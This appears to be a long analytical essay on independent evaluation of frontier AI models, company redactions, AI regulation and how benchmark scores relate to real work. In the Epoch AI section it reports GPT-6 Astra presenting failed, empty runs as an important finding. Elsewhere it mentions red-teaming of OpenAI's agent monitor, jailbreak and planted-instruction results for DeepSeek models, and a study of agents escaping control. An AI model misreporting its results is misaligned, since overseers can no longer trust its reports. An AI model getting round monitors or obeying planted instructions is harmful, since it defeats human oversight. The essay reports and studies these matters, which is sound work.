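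Most of the evidence in METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 came from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of its team that tracks AI research and development (METR, 2026). METR also had access to the model, with its reasoning visible, for ten business days and ran a small number of tests to complement this evidence. The evaluation does not confirm the 212 scores, because METR interpreted them but did not rerun the benchmarks.

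METR had another ten business days that month to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, and it used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR (2026) states that it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with Anthropic's own safety thresholds. It also did not try to assess whether the model had good aims. A company that writes "METR evaluated this model" therefore tells readers very little unless it also states what question METR was trying to answer.

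The evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 followed the same pattern. METR worked unpaid and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text. METR (2026) found the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR published these conclusions, dated 23 September, on 9 November. By then it had released a report based on far more internal information, in which the version it had tested appears as "Model 3 Early". The name suggests that METR tested an early version, so the findings may not apply exactly to the released model.

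### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's deepest assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR also saw figures on the computing used for different kinds of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It drew on this evidence to estimate a 1.9-fold speed-up.

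Access like this lets an evaluator compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one such comparison. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

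Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close to two that estimate was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Testing the public product could not have revealed the understatement.

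The difference matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the automation of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

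The internal evidence also seems to have changed some minds at METR. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a METR staff member, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because METR's conclusion was far from what its staff had expected, METR probably did not start with the conclusion it wanted.

The assessment still had two large gaps. METR worked from records and interviews, and according to Brinsa it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It could check whether Anthropic had drawn reasonable conclusions from its scores, but it could not rerun the tests to check the scores themselves. If Anthropic's own graders were too generous to the newest models, METR's estimate probably has the same error.

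The second gap is that readers cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. The redactions therefore matter, because a second team might well reach a different conclusion if it could see the evidence.

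In October, Anthropic gave METR access on more permanent terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what information falls into those categories.

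Evaluators working inside a company can also test its systems by hand. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the software OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. This is stronger evidence than an interview because the testers could see for themselves whether an attack worked.

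### Who tests what

METR is one of several outside evaluators, which differ in who pays them and what they test.

| Evaluator | Who pays | What it mainly tests | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | British taxpayers | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomy, safeguards | Research, free testing software and some results |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | American taxpayers | Risks to national security, including from foreign models | Guidance and some evaluations |
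| METR | Donors, including AISI | Long tasks, AI research, loss of control | Reports, some with redactions |
| Epoch AI | Mostly grants, plus commissioned work | General ability, mathematics, software | Scores, data and code |
| Vals AI | Investors and business customers | Law, finance, medicine, coding | Rankings, with many questions kept private |
| Artificial Analysis | Business customers | General ability, speed, price | Rankings and methods |

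The outside evaluators that test models before release concentrate on dangers. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, has sections on independent external testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Outside companies such as Vals AI test claims that a model has improved at law or medicine, but usually only after launch. A buyer who reads that outsiders tested a model before release therefore can't assume that they checked the figures in the launch table.

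Government institutes have their own funding, and their staff may know secrets about weapons or hacking that private testers don't. But their access to unreleased models mostly depends on agreements with developers. Some of AISI's findings, including those from its simulated security exercises with GPT-6 Astra, reach the public through the developer's system card, so the developer has a say in how much of the work readers see.

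CAISI, part of NIST, had more freedom when it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, because anyone can download those models without the company's help. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. GPT-5-mini also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's models for similar performance.

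The differences in security were much larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

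All seven models are now out of date. CAISI, the evaluator, was independent of the companies but not of national policy. It belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and it had been told to study Chinese models. However, anyone who doubts the results can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the public tests. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, told a conference in October that reproducing a test may require this kind of access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No outsider has such access to Claude, Gemini or the GPT-6 models.

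### How independent are they?

Money is the most obvious way to influence an evaluator, and METR has largely prevented AI companies from using it. METR takes no payment from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It has a small contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the largest models in the European Union. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. On funding, it is more independent than an ordinary financial auditor, whose client pays for the audit, and than Epoch AI was when OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath.

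METR accepts large amounts of free use of AI companies' models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Free tokens and company laptops come close to operational dependence. METR could probably afford to buy the tokens, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

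In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, too few staff and too many personal ties to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

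An evaluator that might lose its access has a reason to soften its criticism. In May, METR published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Three months later, Anthropic let METR examine more of its internal data than ever before. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can know how Anthropic would have responded to a harsher review, or to one published just before a major launch.

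METR agrees with part of Gyges's case. It told readers not to rely on its evaluation of Sol as formal accountability, and it has no power to delay a release. They disagree about whether an evaluator without power is still useful. METR supports trying out methods now, without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. Gyges fears that presenting METR as a check on Anthropic will make it easier to avoid real oversight. The August risk report supports METR's view that such an evaluator can be useful, because METR's staff found and published a discrepancy that would otherwise have stayed private. Gyges's fear would come true if legislators treated voluntary arrangements as a reason not to require anything more.

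Staffing and time also limit what an evaluator can find. Two and a half people can't check much of what a company with thousands of employees does. The ten business days for an ordinary pre-release evaluation amount to 14 calendar days, while METR's full time-horizon measurement takes at least a week or two. One run in MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding test, lasted 19 days. As models become able to do longer jobs, a two-week evaluation can show less of what they can do. It also leaves no time to write harder tasks if the first set proves too easy.

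A company can also benefit from a high estimate of what its models can do. Anthropic invited METR in as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and a doubling in the pace of improvement might attract investors even though it may alarm people worried about AI risk. There is no sign that the share sale influenced METR, whose report was full of caveats. Still, a finding isn't necessarily honest just because it makes the company sound dangerous.

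### Why companies want secrecy

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because a competitor could use Anthropic's methods to train its own models faster.

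METR accepts much of this. It sees value in developers being able to share technical details in confidence, and considers it reasonable for them to check a report for accidental leaks. It also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier this year and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

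Evaluators mainly want to be able to publish their conclusions despite confidentiality terms. METR's terms improved during 2026. In June, OpenAI could legally have blocked METR from publishing conclusions about risk. By November, METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic and report whether they depended on redacted evidence. Readers who know that important evidence is missing can at least give the conclusions less weight.

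Outside studies can be published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's study of the risk that AI agents inside a company could escape its control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where explicitly noted. But the later study was about how quickly a company improves its models, which competitors would very much want to know.

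Anthropic's argument for secrecy is strongest for training methods and weakest for letting the company itself decide what counts as secret, since a neutral person could make that decision or a public authority could read the full version. Mowshowitz wishes Anthropic had redacted less but thinks the report was worth having despite the redactions. He suggests that Congress should subpoena the unredacted text.

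### What the law requires

As of December 2026, neither California nor the European Union requires an outsider to verify the scores in a launch announcement. Their rules on frontier models deal with severe risks, and the two differ quite a lot in how they treat outside evaluators.

California's SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the first US law on frontier AI safety, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

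When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can serve as the required report, and that the developer must disclose whether third-party evaluators were involved. The developer can therefore comply by stating that none were. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

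An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The audits would have begun in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. In its text, available in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Legislature states its intention to create "more transparency".

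Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, considers this too weak. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without robust third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Anthropic's August report supports this argument, because a state official who read only the public version could not have known that it understated the acceleration.

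The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers of the most powerful models to having qualified independent evaluators test them, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The developer reports its results to the European AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

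Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. It requires the developers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods and to report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A developer that has not signed the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Act does not require the evaluator to come from outside the company.

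Californians can learn whether a developer used outside evaluators, but the developer doesn't have to use any. In Europe, developers that sign the code have to look for outside evaluators, but much of what the evaluators find may be reported only to the regulator.

Outside testing is still voluntary at the federal level in the United States. Anthropic says it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

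Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would make little difference to METR, which already manages without the companies' money. A legal right of access would matter much more, because it would prevent a developer from ending an evaluation it disliked and allow a second team to examine the evidence that only METR has seen.

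## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work

An evaluator with full access can confirm that a model earned its score. An employer wants to know whether the share of real tasks that the model can finish without help rises with the score, and by how much.

Test scores and performance on real work need not rise together. Suppose a job has ten requirements, and a model has the same, independent chance of meeting each one.

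| Chance of meeting each requirement | Jobs with all ten met |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A test with partial credit would show a 25-point gain from the first row to the second and a nine-point gain from the second to the last, while the employer would see gains of 34 and 55 points. These figures are only illustrative because real requirements aren't independent, but partial credit can rise for a long time before anyone can hand over a whole job.

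### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI models tasks from his own work, and they failed all of them. Epoch AI then collected more of the work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the models' output by the standards it applies to employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. At 65%, a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Hong and colleagues add that this score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier criteria.

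GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. This failure would be hard to catch without redoing the work. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a graph too cluttered to read easily. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involve judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

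Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step and has removed it from the test. It is the only task removed so far. Removing tasks that models master keeps the average score low, as the filter in Humanity's Last Exam does, so the number of tasks removed is a better measure of progress than the average score.

In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reports that none met the standard for an employee. Users describe a similar gap. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but finds it well behind people in parts of many tasks. He says the gaps are now harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors.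 In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra's intelligence highly but still does most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5.

### Paid freelance projects

Epoch AI is one small organisation with unusual work, whereas the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's, with no partial credit.

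When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or six. On 8 November 2026, a reader quoted that figure as if it were current in a comment under the article by Hong and colleagues. The next day, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had completed 41.3%, or about 99 projects.

This is the best evidence that progress on tests does carry over. The projects are paid work judged by a client's standard, and the share completed rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. However, a general index only loosely predicts results on particular work. GPT-6 Astra was only five points behind Fable 5.2 on the ECI in November, but it completed 20.8% of the projects, half as many as Fable 5.2. Both scores come from Anthropic's table. Freelance projects also differ from much salaried work in having a written brief and a finished product.

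### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish tasks that the company's researchers give them, which were not designed as tests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated rates of success without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
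|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task matters as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs a finished model for its users (inference and serving code).

The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains the method behind its figures. An AI classifier reads the record of each session, estimates how long a person would have needed and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. If agents fail more often in those sessions, the published success rates are too high. The classifier may also accept work that the researcher later throws away, just as automatic tests can pass code that maintainers reject. OpenAI updated its method for the November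 comparison, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series.

Udinmwen (2026) overstates how often agents fail when describing them, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, as failing 75% of the inference tasks. An agent that finishes after a researcher corrects it once has not worked unaided, but it has not failed either. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, agents would have completed over 70% of such tasks with or without help, compared with the published 35% for unaided work. The lower figure matters to a manager who wants to leave an agent alone overnight, but a researcher who is at the desk anyway may care more about the higher one.

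### When people change what they delegate

EconoTimes notes OpenAI's own warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents. As an invented example, suppose researchers assign only two kinds of task, and agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference code tasks. The overall success rate would then depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

| | Share that is monitoring | Success on monitoring | Success on inference code | Overall success |
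|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 79% | 25% | 52% |
| Same agents, easier mix | 80% | 79% | 25% | 68% |
| Better agents, harder mix | 20% | 89% | 35% | 46% |

In the second row, the overall rate rises by 16 points although the agents are no better. In the last row, the agents improve at both kinds of task, but the overall rate falls. Sorting tasks by how long they take people doesn't solve the problem, because two tasks that each take three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

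By August, OpenAI's researchers were using agents much more for monitoring, which now has a high success rate, but they were also handing over longer and more ambitious work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that outside the company, the share of individual Codex users who submit at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since January.

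A rise this large in both bands is probably due largely to better agents, but nobody can say how much of the 23 points they account for. OpenAI could find out by keeping a sample of the March tasks, with their original files, and giving them to the October agents.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision, and that some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The 26% is a share of all the work, weighted by human time, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so a company could have a high success rate and still delegate very little.

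Google is more cautious about its own research. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but says some components are becoming automated, with people still involved. The commentator Ramez Naam calculated success rates from Google's Gemini 4 documents that are slightly lower than OpenAI's.

### Controlled trials of productivity

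An agent's success rate doesn't show whether people get more done with it, because checking its work also takes time. A controlled trial can show whether they do, by randomly assigning people to do similar work with or without the agent and comparing the results.

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to save 24% of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. The models, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date, so the slowdown can't be used to predict how today's agents affect speed. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason for caution about self-reported time savings. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent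 said they would, hypothetically, give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. That shows how much respondents value the agents, but it is weak evidence of how much time the agents save.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. The design had become less reliable because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which excluded some of the work on which AI helped most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions other approaches, such as automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave. These don't require anyone to work without AI, but someone still has to estimate how long the job would have taken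 by hand.

A newer pilot avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each person to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

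In this pilot, a better model did make people faster, and nobody could choose an easier task. But benchmarks measure work like making a script run faster especially well, because the script can be timed. The pilot also compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. If such work takes up 30% of a researcher's week, doing it 1.8 times as fast saves about 13% of the week. OpenAI similarly says of its own figures that as agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do take up more of people's time and slow the rest of the work.

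### Naam's case that benchmarks overstate

Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's time horizons do not match what happens inside AI companies. Naam converts a model's ECI into a time horizon, then compares it with the length of task that agents inside the company finish 80% of the time, which Naam works out from the company's internal success rates.

For the same models, the time horizon from the ECI is 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. The gap is wider for the best model available on 1 September, whose estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

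Twelve minutes is consistent with OpenAI's other figures, though it sounds implausibly short. If METR's curve has the slope it had for Claude Opus 4.6 and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, it predicts 45% success on three-hour tasks and 35% on six-hour tasks, almost exactly what OpenAI found in October. It also predicts an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

Converting the ECI to a time horizon is the weakest step. METR doesn't trust measurements from its older tasks above about 16 hours, so an estimate of 26.7 hours extrapolates beyond the reliable range. It is also doubtful that a given number of index points corresponds to a fixed multiple of anything. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not how many times better.

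The gap is smaller without the index, but it remains. Press reports put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week, which would make its 80% horizon about four hours, or 20 times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes. Even Claude Opus 4.6, a much weaker model from February, had a measured 80% horizon of an hour and ten minutes, about six times the internal figure.

**Impossible tasks.** Benchmark makers try to remove tasks that nobody could finish. Researchers can't screen their own requests this way, and some of those requests depend on missing data or an idea that doesn't work. Even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens a model's 80% horizon. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours on feasible tasks.

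| Share of tasks that are impossible | Apparent 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 4 hours |
| 5% | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 10% | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 1 in 6 | 12 minutes |
| 20% | None at any length |

One impossible task in six would therefore account for the whole difference at 80%, but not for all of the shortfall on three-hour tasks. The same model should finish about 83% of those, or 69% if one in six were impossible, and OpenAI's agents finished 46%. A human baseline is also missing. If a capable colleague would finish only 85% of these requests without asking a question, then 80% is a very demanding standard for an agent.

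Two other differences lower the internal horizon. First, a researcher may step in when the agent would have succeeded anyway, and OpenAI's unaided rate then excludes that task. Nobody interrupts an agent in METR's tests. Second, METR times people who are new to the code, while OpenAI's time estimates may assume a researcher who already knows it. If they do, and a newcomer would take three times as long, the internal 50% horizon rises from 2.2 hours to 6.6 hours in METR's terms, and the gap at 50% success falls from about 18 times to about six.

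If Anthropic is far ahead, data from OpenAI and Google would miss it. That would undermine only the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare those companies' agents with the best model from any company. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's results with its own models. Claude's score on the Remote Labor Index lends some support to the idea that Anthropic is far ahead. However, Naam points out that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside the company can check whether its agents do better on ordinary work.

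Naam also claims that the internal horizon at 80% grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. OpenAI's figures show faster growth at a 35% success rate. A line through the March results suggests that agents then succeeded 35% of the time on tasks of about 1.6 hours, and by October they did so on tasks of nearly six hours. That is a 3.6-fold increase in seven months, slightly more than the 3.4-fold increase that METR's recent doubling time of about four months would predict. A fixed share of impossible tasks could explain both results, because it would slow growth in the 80% horizon far more than in the 35% one. A change in what researchers delegated could also explain them.

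Naam is right that a benchmark time horizon greatly overstates the length of ordinary work an agent can do alone. The size of the gap is much less certain than ratios such as 33 and 133 make it look. A ratio of six to twenty is easier to defend, and the evidence that the gap is widening depends heavily on the choice of 80%.

### The case that benchmarks understate

Agents have also finished jobs that seemed beyond them based on their test scores. By February 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer) and had moved a very large game to a new platform. These jobs would take a person weeks or months. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by a METR employee, says the results were imperfect but better than a simple reading of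 the horizon would suggest. It guesses that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on software tasks with extremely precise instructions.

Individual successes on long projects are weak evidence that a model can do such work reliably. On METR's curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon has about a 17% chance of completing a job that takes a person a month of full-time work. If companies tried a dozen such jobs and announced only the successes, we would expect to hear of about two. The 17% figure is a guess, because METR had no tasks nearly that long.

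This objection applies less to MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild programs, because Epoch AI counts the failures too and at least one of the programs would take an engineer weeks to rebuild. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the test.

Tests also run out of hard tasks, as METR's earlier set did. According to Planned Obsolescence, that set had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

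A benchmark usually tests one agent on a limited budget, but companies that want a result can spend far more. An attempt at a Terminal-Bench task costs about $14. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices, and a 90th-percentile researcher's agents used $23,000. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, and no single agent's score would have predicted what they could do together.

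Very long projects may also be easier than their length suggests. An hour of debugging is hard to split among several people because each step depends on the one before, but a project of several months usually divides into parts that people can work on at the same time. So agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects, with some agents planning and assigning the work of others. Someone at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, a team has needed about as long as one person, but the two times could quickly diverge for longer tasks.

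For some work, the success rate is the wrong measure. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* notes that any rate above zero would be transformative for something like a scientific breakthrough. An agent that scores 1% by solving one famous mathematics problem in a hundred has still changed the field. A key idea for training a model may also be worth more than hundreds of routine tasks. OpenAI staff told interviewers that Codex had helped generate such ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas they credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra.

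Someone still has to separate the good results from the bad. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI published a batch of AI-produced mathematics on 6 October, then withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised 14 others the next day. The withdrawals followed a sign error that undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Failed attempts use only computing time if a computer can check every step, but otherwise a person has to spend working hours on each one. The interviewees at OpenAI who complained about "AI slop" were describing this loss of time.

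The two cases therefore concern different kinds of work. Browsers and compilers have public standards and thousands of tests, so an agent can find its own mistakes and try again. Epoch AI's research plans have neither, and the best models failed on them every time. A company could try to turn the second kind of work into the first by writing out exactly what it wants and how to check it, but that is a large job. Planned Obsolescence suggests that dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers who never see the whole might take two months.
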